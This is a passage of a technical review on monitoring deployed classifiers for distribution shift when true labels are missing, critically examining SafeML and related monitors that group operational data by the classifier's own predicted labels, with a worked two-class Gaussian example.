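# Using a classifier's own decisions as labels when monitoring for distribution shift

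## Monitoring a classifier when the true labels do not arrive

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign a photograph of a road sign to a type of sign, or a radar echo to "target" or "no target". Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, then measure its accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right, on similar labelled examples. After deployment, the inputs may change in ways that the examples did not cover. Accuracy can then fall with no outward sign, since a wrong decision looks just like a right one. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call checking that a system still does what its makers intended "functionality monitoring".

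The reference data are the trusted, labelled data from before deployment, and the operational data are the data the classifier receives afterwards. If the operational data came with true labels, monitoring would be simple. *A Self-Organizing Clustering System for Unsupervised Distribution Shift Detection* (2024) describes the popular procedure of tracking the classifier's accuracy and concluding that the data have changed when accuracy drops significantly. This procedure needs a continuous supply of true labels, which most deployed classifiers do not have.

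### Why the labels are missing

True labels for radar detections are expensive and arrive late. A radar detector has to tell the echo of a real object from clutter, the unwanted echoes from its surroundings, and clutter changes with the environment. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that nobody can simply look up whether the detector was right, because the targets do not cooperate and nobody knows beforehand when or where they will appear or what path they will take. To label an echo, someone has to verify it by hand, find a second source that corroborates it, or analyse the recording afterwards.

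In some industries, cost alone rules out labelling all the data. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, studied the problem while working with the telecoms company Ericsson, where machines produce data far faster than people can read them and a correct label may require a domain expert. Existing methods designed to reduce labelling still needed labels for 5% of a data stream on average, and sometimes for all of it.

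Some true labels never become available. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates monitoring before a prediction reaches its users from monitoring after it. Before users receive a prediction, there is often no outcome to compare it with, but a warning at that stage could still prevent a bad decision. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after deployment, although reliable true labels are often unavailable at scale in live operation.

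### One input, two classes

In a simple invented example, two classes, 0 and 1, are equally common, and each item's input is a single number. Inputs of class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1,1). Inputs of class 1 follow N(+1,1). The classifier assigns class 1 when the input exceeds 0 and class 0 otherwise, which is the best possible rule for these distributions. In each class, 84.1% of inputs fall on the correct side of 0, so accuracy is 84.1%.

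After deployment, class 1 moves to N(0,1), while class 0 and the classifier's threshold of 0 stay the same. The classifier still gets 84.1% of class 0 right but only 50% of class 1, so its accuracy falls to the average of the two, 67.1%. Retraining would not help much, because the classes now overlap far more and even the best threshold, −0.5, yields only 69.1%. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) uses a one-input threshold of the same kind to show that errors arise where the two distributions overlap.

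The numbers in the invented case, both here and wherever it reappears, were calculated for this reference using the normal distribution and do not come from any published experiment.

### Has the data changed, and does it matter?

Shift detection means deciding whether the operational data come from a different distribution than the reference data. Accuracy estimation means estimating what share of the classifier's decisions on the operational data is correct. In the example, the data have shifted and the correct accuracy estimate is 67.1%, but knowing that the data have shifted is not enough to work out that figure.

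Many real changes in the data are harmless. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that studies fish behaviour. A statistical test will detect any consistent change in water temperature, even one too small to affect how the fish behave. Raising an alarm at every such change wastes the time of whoever has to investigate it.

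Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore call a shift harmful if a chosen measure of expected loss, such as the error rate, is higher on the new data than on the old data by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. In the example, the error rate rises from 15.9% to 32.9%, so the shift is harmful at a tolerance of five percentage points but not at twenty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply the same criterion to the average loss since monitoring began, so a short period of high loss after a long period of low loss may not count as harmful.

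### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the input X and the true label Y changes.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with points in a unit square, where the label depends, up to a little noise, on whether a point lies outside an arc of radius ½ around one corner. The points are spread evenly over the square before the shift and concentrated towards that corner afterwards. The arc stays in place, so a model that learned it well still works. A covariate shift can also change the class proportions. In this example, ignoring the noise, the share of points inside the arc rises from about 20% to about 48% (calculated here, not taken from their paper).

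In a label shift, the class proportions change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) studies this setting. The standard example is a flu season, when more patients have flu but the symptoms of flu stay the same. In the invented case, suppose class 1 grows from half of all items to 90%. The classifier is right 84.1% of the time in each class, so its accuracy stays at 84.1% whatever the mix, but a threshold of about −1.1 would now reach 93.0%. Podkopaev and Ramdas measure harm against past performance, so this missed gain in accuracy does not count as harm in their sense.

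In a concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes. The inputs may change too, as when a virus mutates and its symptoms change, so that the same set of symptoms points to a different diagnosis. They may also stay the same, as when a telecoms operator decides that a familiar pattern in its router logs is a fault after all. Pham and colleagues warn that detectors without labels cannot reliably catch a concept shift when the inputs stay the same, because they work by detecting changes in the inputs.

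These terms are not entirely distinct, and their use varies. Souza and colleagues note that label shift also changes P(Y|X) wherever classes overlap, but it still counts as label shift as long as the distribution of inputs within each class does not change. Pham and colleagues call covariate shift "data drift" and use "concept drift" only when the input distribution stays the same.

The running example is a concept shift in which the distribution of inputs also changes. The classes remain equally common, but the probability that an item with input 1 belongs to class 1 falls from 88.1% before deployment to 81.8%. Souza and colleagues describe a similar case, in which both classes move up by two units and items of one class land where the old boundary assigns them to the other. Because simply moving the data is enough to produce a concept shift that also changes the inputs, they see no reason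 to accept an earlier view that such shifts are rare.

None of the three types of shift is always harmful or always benign. If a covariate shift gathers all the inputs in the example between −0.5 and 0.5, the threshold is still the best one, but its accuracy is at most 73.1% at any point in that range. A concept shift that moves class 1 away from class 0, to N(3,1), instead raises accuracy to 92.0%. These cases support Podkopaev and Ramdas's conclusion that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on its type. The type still matters because several methods of monitoring without labels work only if the shift is of one particular type, and nobody can verify the type from the inputs alone.

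### What a monitor measures

A class-conditional distribution is the distribution of the inputs that belong to one class. In the example, the class-conditional distribution of class 1 is N(+1,1) before deployment and N(0,1) after.

Many monitors compare two distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, over all values x, between the share of items at or below x in one data set and the share in the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For class 1, the largest difference is at x = 0.5, where the share at or below that point rose from 30.9% before deployment to 69.1% afterwards, giving a distance of 0.383. If the monitor pools both classes and compares all reference inputs with all operational inputs, the distance is only 0.191, because the half of the data that has not moved dilutes the difference.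 This is a good reason to compare each class separately.

A confusion matrix is the table of how often items of each true class receive each predicted label, the predicted label being the class that the classifier assigns (many papers call it a pseudo-label). For the example it looks like this:

| True class | Before: assigned 0 | Before: assigned 1 | After: assigned 0 | After: assigned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
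| 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Before deployment, the errors in the two directions cancel, so the classifier assigns class 1 to half of all items, which is the true proportion. After deployment, it assigns class 1 to 32.9% of items, although half are still in that class. Zang and colleagues call a difference between the predicted and true class proportions pseudo-label shift. Here it is 17.1 percentage points.

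Many classifiers also attach a confidence to each decision, and they are well calibrated if that confidence matches how often their decisions are correct. Zang and colleagues explain that if a detector is well calibrated, close to 90% of its decisions should be correct among echoes with an average confidence of 0.9. A classifier that is calibrated on the reference data may not stay calibrated after a shift. For example, one that learned to assign 88.1% confidence to an input of 1 would be overconfident after a shift that made 81.8% the correct figure.

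### The circle

A class-by-class comparison requires operational data sorted by class, and an exact confusion matrix for those data requires their true labels. Without true labels, the only labels available are the classifier's own decisions, which some monitors use. SafeML II, a monitor for traffic-sign recognition that Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues describe in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, sorts incoming images by the classifier's decisions and then compares each group with the training data for that class.

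Self-labelling means treating a classifier's predicted labels as true labels when monitoring that same classifier. The monitor is meant to check whether the classifier still works, but part of its evidence is the classifier's own output. This circularity is obvious in accuracy estimation, where scoring the decisions against themselves gives 100% both before and after the shift. It is harder to spot in shift detection, because the inputs are genuine and only their sorting into classes is suspect. In the example, half of class 1 now lies below the threshold of 0, so those items go into the group for class 0 and are missing from the group that the monitor compares with the old class 1.

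Zang and colleagues point out that operational inputs and the classifier's outputs do not by themselves determine its true accuracy. Monitoring must therefore rely on something more, and researchers disagree about what. Some use predicted labels in place of true ones when sorting operational data by class. Others use the number of items the classifier puts in each class, after correcting those counts with the confusion matrix from the reference data. Still others use confidence scores to judge which decisions to believe, or to estimate how many are correct overall. Another proposal is to add a second model and treat its disagreements with the first as signs of error. Finally, some researchers hold that people must supply true labels for at least some of the operational data.

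## The view that predicted labels can stand in for true ones

The rationale for sorting operational data by predicted label is that an accurate classifier's labels are mostly right. If a road sign classifier was right 98% of the time before deployment, nearly all the images it labels "60 km/h" should show 60 km/h signs. If those images stop resembling the 60 km/h signs in the reference data, something has probably changed.

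SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues published in 2020, is the clearest case of this approach. It is practical because it needs no true labels after deployment and uses only the inputs and the decisions, so it works with any classifier. Most importantly, Aslansefat and colleagues found that their distances tended to be large where accuracy was low. If that held in general, an operator could notice a fall in accuracy from unlabelled data alone. Other researchers have adopted the method. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications in intrusion detection, autonomous driving, robotics and drone inspection of wind turbine blades, and adds that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML.

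### The procedure

Before deployment, developers train the classifier on the reference data and measure its accuracy. They then store the empirical cumulative distribution function for every class and every input feature, which gives the share of training items at or below each possible value. For 43 types of road sign and colour images of 30 by 30 pixels, each image has 2,700 features, so they store about 116,000 functions.

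After deployment, a buffer collects incoming items until there are enough for a comparison. The classifier assigns a class to each item, and the monitor groups the items by these predicted labels and computes the same curves for each group. Aslansefat and colleagues call the predicted labels "untrusted labels" in the description that accompanies their code.

The monitor then measures how far each group's curves lie from the stored curves for that class. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is one option. The Kuiper distance adds together the largest gaps in each direction, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, and the Anderson–Darling distance sums weighted gaps along their whole length. Aslansefat and colleagues also tried combining the last two into the Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling distance.

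An expert chooses thresholds in advance that determine how the system responds to the distance. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's decisions. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data and repeats the comparison. If it is much too large, a person takes over, such as the driver of a partly automated car.

### From an error bound to a distance

Aslansefat and colleagues justify the use of distances with a bound on the error of the best possible classifier. Given an input x, such a classifier chooses the more probable class, so its chance of being wrong is the smaller of the two class probabilities. The smaller of two non-negative numbers a and b is never more than a^λ b^(1−λ), for any λ between 0 and 1. Applying this inequality at every x and integrating gives the Chernoff bound:

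P(error) ≤ P(0)^λ P(1)^(1−λ) ∫ p(x|0)^λ p(x|1)^(1−λ) dx

Here P(0) and P(1) are the class proportions, and p(x|0) and p(x|1) are the densities of the inputs within each class. The integral measures how much the classes overlap. Aslansefat and colleagues set λ to ½ for simplicity, which turns the formula into the Bhattacharyya bound. In the invented example, the bound before deployment is 30.3%, while the true error rate is 15.9%. Aslansefat and colleagues accept such overestimates because assuming too many errors does not make a system less safe.

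To get from densities to cumulative distributions, they assume that the two classes are equally common and that a single threshold T separates them. If class 0 lies mostly below T, the errors are the items of class 0 above T and the items of class 1 below it. With F₀ and F₁ for the two cumulative distribution functions, this gives:

P(error) = ½ [1 − (F₀(T) − F₁(T))]

The published equation lacks the factor of ½. At the best threshold, F₀(T) − F₁(T) is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two classes. In the invented case this distance is 0.683, and with the factor included, the formula gives the correct error rate of 15.9%.

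Up to this point, the distance is between two different classes, and a larger distance means fewer errors. But SafeML compares a class with itself at two different times, where a larger distance is supposed to mean more errors. Aslansefat and colleagues set the error approximately equal to the distance, which reverses the relationship they have just derived. The Chernoff bound does not support this step, because it describes how well two classes can be told apart and has no term for a class whose distribution changes. Aslansefat and colleagues do caution that some of the distances can exceed 1 and may need rescaling before they are used as accuracy estimates.

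There is a better reason to expect a connection, at least when the groups are correct. Suppose a classifier has one input and a fixed threshold. Its accuracy on class 1 is the share of that class above the threshold, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest change in the share above any threshold. The accuracy on class 1 therefore cannot change by more than the distance, so a small distance rules out a large fall. In the invented case, this accuracy falls by 34.1 percentage points, and the distance is 0.383, or 38.3 points.

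This guarantee limits how much accuracy can change, but it does not give the accuracy itself. Before deployment, each class is at distance 0 from itself, so one minus the distance would put accuracy at 100%, when it is 84.1%. The guarantee also does not show whether accuracy rises or falls. If class 1 moves away from class 0, to N(3,1), its distance from the old class 1 is 0.683, which would trigger human intervention even though the classifier now gets 99.9% of the class right. Applying the guarantee also requires knowing which items belong to class 1.

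### The 2020 experiments

Aslansefat and colleagues first tested SafeML on three artificial data sets called XOR, Spiral and Circle, each with two input features and two classes. In XOR, the points fill a square and each class occupies two diagonally opposite quarters. They trained five classifiers on each data set: a classification tree, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a random forest and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA can only draw a straight line between the classes, which does not work well on these shapes.

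On XOR, LDA's true accuracy over ten rounds of testing averaged 59% and was 51% at its lowest. The estimates from the distances ranged from 76% (Wasserstein) to 99% (Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling), with Kolmogorov–Smirnov at 77%. The other four classifiers had true accuracies averaging about 99% or more, and their Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimates were all about 93%. The table compares the estimates with the lowest true accuracy, which Aslansefat and colleagues consider the more relevant figure for safety.

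| Data set | Distance | Gap for LDA (percentage points) | Gap for the other four classifiers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 26 | 4 to 7 |
| XOR | Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling | 48 | 0 to 2 |
| Spiral | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 10 | 2 to 6 |
| Spiral | Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling | 53 | 0 to 16 |
| Circle | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 33 | 0 to 11 |
| Circle | Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling | 50 | 2 to 24 |

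The estimates are worst for LDA, where a warning was most needed. The small gaps for the other classifiers are also less impressive than they look. On XOR, the Wasserstein–Anderson–Darling estimate was 98.6% for LDA and between 99.5% and 99.7% for the rest, so it came close for the good classifiers because it was close to 100% for every classifier. The Bhattacharyya estimate, the one nearest to the original derivation, was about 50% for the four good classifiers, which is the value of the bound when two equally common classes have identical distributions.

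Aslansefat and colleagues do not state whether they grouped the test items by true or by predicted labels, but their figures suggest they used predicted labels. Groups based on true labels do not depend on the classifier, so they would have given LDA much the same distances as the other classifiers. Instead, LDA's Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 16 points lower.

If so, these experiments did test self-labelling, though without any distribution shift, because the training and test items came from the same data set. The distances varied with how badly LDA had sorted the items. This counts in the method's favour, because it means that a classifier's mistakes can have a detectable effect on its groups. The effect was too small, however, to bring any of the XOR estimates near 59%.

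SafeML can also completely fail to detect mistakes on XOR, because it compares one feature at a time and each feature on its own has the same distribution in both classes. A classifier that swapped the two classes on every item would have an accuracy of zero, yet the groups formed from its predictions would match the stored curves as well as the correct groups would.

The fourth data set, CICIDS2017, contains simulated network traffic with labelled attacks. Aslansefat and colleagues used Wednesday's recording, which contains attempts to overload a server, and Thursday's, which contains attacks on web applications. They split each recording at random 100 times, using 70% for training and testing and 30% for estimating accuracy, so again nothing shifted between the two parts. On Wednesday's data, the Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best and the Chernoff measure did worst. On Thursday's,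 the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best, but their results varied considerably between splits.

The formal correlation analysis in the 2020 paper supports the method less than later summaries suggest. Aslansefat and colleagues correlated the distances with the classes in Wednesday's traffic, which shows that different kinds of traffic have different distributions, but not that distance is related to accuracy. The evidence for that relationship is the comparison of estimated with true accuracy in the tables and plots. They call their findings preliminary and point out that some classifiers tolerate a certain amount of shift, so a large distance need not mean a loss of accuracy.

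### Road signs and misread images

The 2021 version, SafeML II, extended the method to images and added a check for differences due to chance. Aslansefat and colleagues tested it on a neural network that recognised 43 types of German road sign with 98.0% accuracy. They compared images pixel by pixel, separately for red, green and blue. For each distance, they resampled the data 1,000 times to find out how likely a difference that large was to arise by chance, and they discarded distances with a p-value of 0.05 or more.

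Aslansefat and colleagues looked most closely at the 60 km/h sign. The network had misread 15 of the sign's 450 test images, and they wanted to see how SafeML II would react to these errors. The distances were largest in the middle of the image, where the number is. Before they added the check on chance differences, the background had also shown up as different.

Unlike the written procedure, this experiment grouped images by their true labels. Aslansefat and colleagues knew that all 450 images showed a 60 km/h sign and which 15 the network had misread. A monitor in a car on the road would have neither piece of information. It would have grouped the 15 images by the network's predicted labels, most likely with many correctly recognised signs. The experiment shows that misread images differ from typical training images, but not that the monitor would have detected them.

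Aslansefat and colleagues also estimated the network's accuracy on five types of sign that matter for safety. The Wasserstein estimate was the closest for three of them. The Anderson–Darling estimate was closer for "crossroads ahead", and a rival method, which used the lower end of a confidence interval, was the closest for "yield". Without the check on chance differences, the Wasserstein distance did not track changes in true accuracy, so the researchers concluded that the original SafeML does not always work.

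*Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, a later study by Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, reports a similar pattern in street scenes. They cut out pictures of objects from nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated scenes recorded by test vehicles, and trained a neural network to sort them into 23 classes. Average accuracy was 91%. Roadside barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and conspicuously large distances, which they attribute to the many different kinds of barrier in that class. They had true labels for their test images but do not state whether they formed the groups from these or from the network's decisions. The test images were also a random part of the same collection, so the result shows that varied classes are harder to recognise but does not show that the method can detect a shift on the road.

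### How many items, and how large a distance?

SafeML leaves the buffer size and the threshold to the user. The test may miss a real difference if the buffer holds too few items, but too many delay the warning. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, proposed a way to set both. They set the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many items a statistical test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. Their starting value for the threshold is the distance between a sample of the training data and the items the classifier gets wrong on labelled test data.

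The test used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and classifiers that distinguished safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles. The power analysis gave a sample size of 91 items, which was raised to 120, or four seconds of simulated driving. Misclassified items lay farther from the training data than correctly classified ones on every measure. For the nearest-neighbours classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.083 for misclassified items and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. The difference remained when equal numbers of each were drawn, so it was not merely due to there being fewer misclassified items.

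To test the threshold, Farhad and colleagues counted how often it flagged batches in which every item was wrong and how often it flagged batches in which 80% were right. They say they chose these extreme cases deliberately. For the moderate driving style, every measure except the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance gave a workable threshold. For the dangerous style, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse. Neither result shows how the monitor would treat a batch that is 60% right. The invented classifier is 67.1% accurate after the shift, so it would produce batches of about that kind.

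On the German road signs, correctly and incorrectly classified items separated completely, but Farhad and colleagues had made the task easier. Their network was 99.7% accurate and made too few mistakes to study, so they left one type of sign out of its training. Most of the misclassified items were then signs of that type, which are easier to spot than ordinary confusions between familiar signs. The researchers also took their features from the network's last layer instead of the raw pixels, so this version requires access to the network's internals.

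Labels play a different role here than in the original procedure. True labels are used to separate the items the classifier got right from those it got wrong when the threshold is set, which is possible only before deployment. In operation, the monitor compares the whole buffer with a sample of the training data, without sorting the buffer by class. This avoids grouping items wrongly, but it gives up the class-by-class comparison that self-labelling was meant to allow. The 2022 results are therefore not evidence that predicted labels make good groups.

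### From a threshold to a score

A year later, in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, the same group (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) replaced the pass-or-fail threshold with a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the share of wrong decisions in a batch. To calibrate it, they assembled batches of labelled data with a known mix of right and wrong items, from all wrong to all right. They then measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a curve that converts distance into a share of errors. An operator could use the score to set a stricter limit in some places, such as near schools.

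Farhad and colleagues calibrated the score on road signs with artificial fog and frost, which reduced the network's accuracy from 99.6% to 64%. They applied it to new batches of 50 images and rejected every batch with a score above 0.5. On new images with fog and frost, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 11 batches, none wrongly, and missed one bad batch. On images with frost and snow, it rejected 14, 7 of them wrongly, and missed three. On images with two kinds of blur, neither used in the calibration, it rejected 13, 5 of them wrongly, and missed none.

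The score works beyond the exact conditions of its calibration, but with more false alarms. With the other distances, between 47% and 74% of the rejections on blurred images were false. The conversion from distance to errors depends on the kind of change. Two changes can move the inputs equally far but cause very different numbers of errors, and a curve fitted to fog would give the same estimate for both.

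The new score did better than the fixed-threshold method from earlier work. On the fog and frost images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold published in 2022 missed 97 bad batches, and 72 of its 89 rejections were false. A retuned threshold rejected nothing and missed 104. At a comparable setting, the new score missed 15, and 16 of its 139 rejections were false. These figures are only approximate, because the number of bad batches should be the same for every method, but the published counts imply totals between 104 and 164.

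Here too, the calibration relies on known right and wrong decisions, and in operation the monitor compares whole batches without grouping them by class.

### Self-labelling in the current version

Although the later experiments moved away from self-labelling, the documented procedure for the SafeML software, as of July 2026, is still to buffer incoming items and group them by predicted label. No buffer size or threshold is generally valid, so users have to choose and test both for their own application. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, also describes tuning thresholds as a remaining challenge.

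According to SafeML's *Frequently asked questions*, a small distance does not prove that a classifier is safe, because it shows only how similar the data are in one sample, under one measure.

Grouping by predicted label can work only if the classifier still sorts most operational items correctly, or if its mistakes change the groups enough to be detected. To safeguard the first condition, the 2021 procedure assumes that the reference data are well labelled, roughly balanced and cover most situations, and it requires high accuracy, for example above 95%, before the classifier is used. This accuracy requirement would have excluded LDA on XOR. But developers can check accuracy only on the reference data, whereas the quality of the groups depends on accuracy on operational data.

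## What predicted labels do to a class-by-class comparison

When a monitor groups operational data by predicted label, the classifier's rule determines exactly which inputs fall into each group. This makes it possible to calculate how far a class-by-class comparison using these groups differs from one based on true labels.

### A predicted class is a region of inputs

Let p(x) be the density of all operational inputs, f(x) the class that the classifier assigns to input x, and q_k the share of items it assigns to class k. The inputs with predicted label k then have this density:

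p(x | f(x) = k) = p(x) / q_k where f(x) = k, and 0 everywhere else

The distribution of inputs predicted as class k is the distribution of all inputs, restricted to the region that the classifier assigns to k and rescaled so that it adds up to 1. In the running example, predicted class 1 is everything above 0.

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the inputs that really belong to class k:

p(x | Y = k) = p(x) P(Y = k | x) / P(Y = k)

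In the true distribution of a class, every input counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to that class. Before deployment, an input of 1 has an 88.1% chance of belonging to class 1 and an input of −1 has an 11.9% chance. Sorting by predicted label replaces these probabilities with 100% and 0%. The resulting distribution matches the true one only if the classifier never makes a mistake.

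The true label Y does not appear in the first formula. The classifier computes the predicted labels from the inputs, so they add no information about the true labels and only divide the inputs into groups. A monitor that compares the contents and size of every group with those of its counterpart in the reference data is therefore comparing the two input distributions piece by piece. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024) accept this limit for their monitor, DriftLens, in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*. They write that without true labels, the only drift they can consider is a change in the input distribution.

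### A false alarm when nothing has changed

SafeML takes its reference classes from trusted labels but forms its operational groups from predicted ones, so the two would differ even if the data had not changed. In the running example, 15.9% of true class 1 lies below 0, but none of predicted class 1 does. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them is therefore 0.159 before any shift.

With samples of n and m items, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the distance exceeds about 1.358 √((n + m)/(nm)). For two equal samples, this critical value falls to 0.159 at about 146 items each. At that size the test raises a false alarm at least half the time, and with much larger samples it almost always does. If the reference sample is far larger than the operational one, as training data usually are, the critical value reaches 0.159 with only about 73 operational items.

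More accurate reference labels do not help, because the mismatch comes from comparing correctly labelled reference data with data that the classifier has labelled, sometimes wrongly. Farhad and colleagues state that SafeML assumes a trusted data set with no uncertainty in its labels. The same mismatch would explain why SafeML's distances on XOR were larger for LDA even though the data had not shifted.

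The problem is smaller for accurate classifiers, but it does not disappear. The region that the classifier assigns to class k contains the whole predicted group but only the part of the true class that the classifier recognises. The probabilities that the two distributions give this region therefore differ by the share of the class that the classifier misses. In SafeML II's test, the classifier missed 15 of the 450 signs for 60 km/h, or 3.3%. Comparing one pixel at a time may show a smaller difference, because no single pixel decides which region an image falls into.

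### How a real shift shrinks

After class 1 moves to N(0,1), its distance is 0.383 when both samples use true labels and 0.247 when both use predicted labels. The class 1 items that fell below 0 are the clearest sign of the shift, but the classifier has removed them from the group.

If the reference keeps its true labels, the distance rises from 0.159 to 0.227, which is an even weaker signal. A smaller shift might not register at all. If class 1 moves only halfway, to N(0.5,1), accuracy falls from 84.1% to 76.6% and the true distance for class 1 is 0.197, but the monitor's distance stays at 0.159. Predicted class 1 never has items below 0, so the gap at 0 is always 0.159, and it remains the largest gap until class 1's mean has moved about two-thirds of the way to 0.

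The new errors are all in predicted class 0. Class 0 has not moved, so the number of its items above the threshold is unchanged, but many more class 1 items now lie below it. The share of misclassified items in predicted class 0 rises from 15.9% to 37.3%. When both data sets use predicted labels, the distance for this group is only about 0.04, because the added class 1 items lie among the class 0 items already there. The test would need about 5,000 items in each data set to reach its critical value for this group. If the reference data has true labels instead, the distance for predicted class 0 is 0.159 both before and after the shift.

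### When the labels change and the inputs do not

Suppose the inputs stay the same but the two classes swap meaning, perhaps because someone reversed a code in the system that defines them. Accuracy falls from 84.1% to 15.9%, and the distribution of true class 1 moves from N(+1,1) to N(−1,1), a distance of 0.683. The classifier still groups the inputs as before, so the distance is 0 if predicted labels are used both before and after the swap.

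The same problem arises with changes other than a complete swap and with other choices of distance. If a change leaves the distribution of the inputs the same, any test computed from the inputs and their predicted labels raises an alarm exactly as often after the change as before it, however many items it uses. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes the same obstacle for methods that correct for a shift using the ratio of how common each input is before and after deployment. When the input distribution is unchanged, that ratio is 1 everywhere, so these methods make no correction.

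With predicted labels on both sides, SafeML's rule of accepting decisions when the distance is small would therefore accept a classifier that is wrong about five times out of six.

The table compares these situations with the harmless label shift from the introduction, in which class 1 grows from half of all items to 90% and accuracy does not change.

| | No shift | Class 1 moves to N(0,1) | Classes swap meaning | Class 1 grows to 90% |
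|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 67.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Class 1 distance, true labels on both sides | 0 | 0.383 | 0.683 | 0 |
| Class 1 distance, true reference labels, predicted operational labels | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Class 1 distance, predicted labels on both sides | 0 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Distance between all inputs, without grouping | 0 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Share of items assigned to class 1 | 50.0% | 32.9% | 50.0% | 77.3% |

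### Labelling the reference data with the same classifier

The simplest fix is to sort the reference data by the classifier's decisions too, instead of by their true labels. Both sides then contain the same kind of mistake, and the distance of 0.159 measured without a shift disappears.

DriftLens takes the neural network's internal representation (embedding) of each item in the reference data and groups these embeddings by predicted label. It summarises each group by its mean and covariance, as if the embeddings followed a normal distribution. During monitoring, it does the same for each window of new data and computes the Fréchet distance between the old and new summaries. This distance grows when a group's centre moves or its spread changes.

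To set its thresholds, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from data without drift, measures their distances from the reference and discards the largest 1%. It uses the largest remaining distance as the threshold. A monitor whose reference data has true labels could also avoid most false alarms with this procedure, since the threshold would be above the permanent distance of 0.159. It would still miss the halfway shift, because that shift leaves the distance unchanged.

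The reference data should be items the classifier was not trained on. A network that has memorised its training data gives nearly every training item its true label, so relabelling those items changes almost nothing and the original mismatch remains. Greco and colleagues suggest using training data for the reference distributions but test or validation data for the thresholds, so the thresholds should at least account for the mismatch.

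This repair does nothing about masking or blindness. It also removes the only sign of classifier error that the mixed comparison provided. On XOR with no shift, for example, using LDA's labels on both sides would shrink the distances to chance differences. This loss is small because the developers already know from testing that LDA is inaccurate on the reference data.

Some false alarms also remain. When class 1 grows to 90%, the accuracy and the distributions within the true classes don't change, but the distance for predicted class 0 is 0.218 even with predicted labels on both sides. The items predicted as class 0 used to be mostly class 0, but now 63% of them belong to class 1.

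### Comparing group sizes, or not grouping at all

A comparison within groups misses changes in the groups' sizes, which can affect accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time when it assigns class 0 and 60% of the time when it assigns class 1. If it assigns each class to half of the items, its accuracy is 77.5%. If the share assigned to class 1 then grows to 90% while the distribution of items within each group stays the same, accuracy drops to 63.5%, but every distance within a group is still 0.

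Comparing group sizes is easy, and in the running example it is also more sensitive than a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs, with or without grouping by predicted label. After class 1 moves, the share of items assigned to it falls from 50.0% to 32.9%. A standard test for the difference between two proportions reaches its 5% critical value with about 64 items in each data set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all inputs needs about 101. Applied only to items predicted as class 1 in both data sets, it needs about 152, even before correcting for testing two groups. With true labels, the test on class 1 would need only about 50 items per data set, roughly 25 of them in that class.

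In this example, sorting by predicted label makes the test weaker than not sorting at all. The distance is larger within predicted class 1 (0.247) than across all inputs (0.191), but after the shift that class contains only a third of the operational data.

Neither alternative can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. When class 1 grows to 90%, accuracy stays the same, but the distance between all inputs is 0.273, compared with 0.191 for the shift that lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points. The share assigned to class 1 also changes more, from 50.0% to 77.3%. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) warns that detectors without true labels, including those that monitor the classifier's output, are prone to false positives because noise is hard to distinguish from a real change in distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018)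 uses the classifier's known error rates to estimate true class proportions from group sizes, but this requires an assumption about the type of shift.

### What grouping is good for

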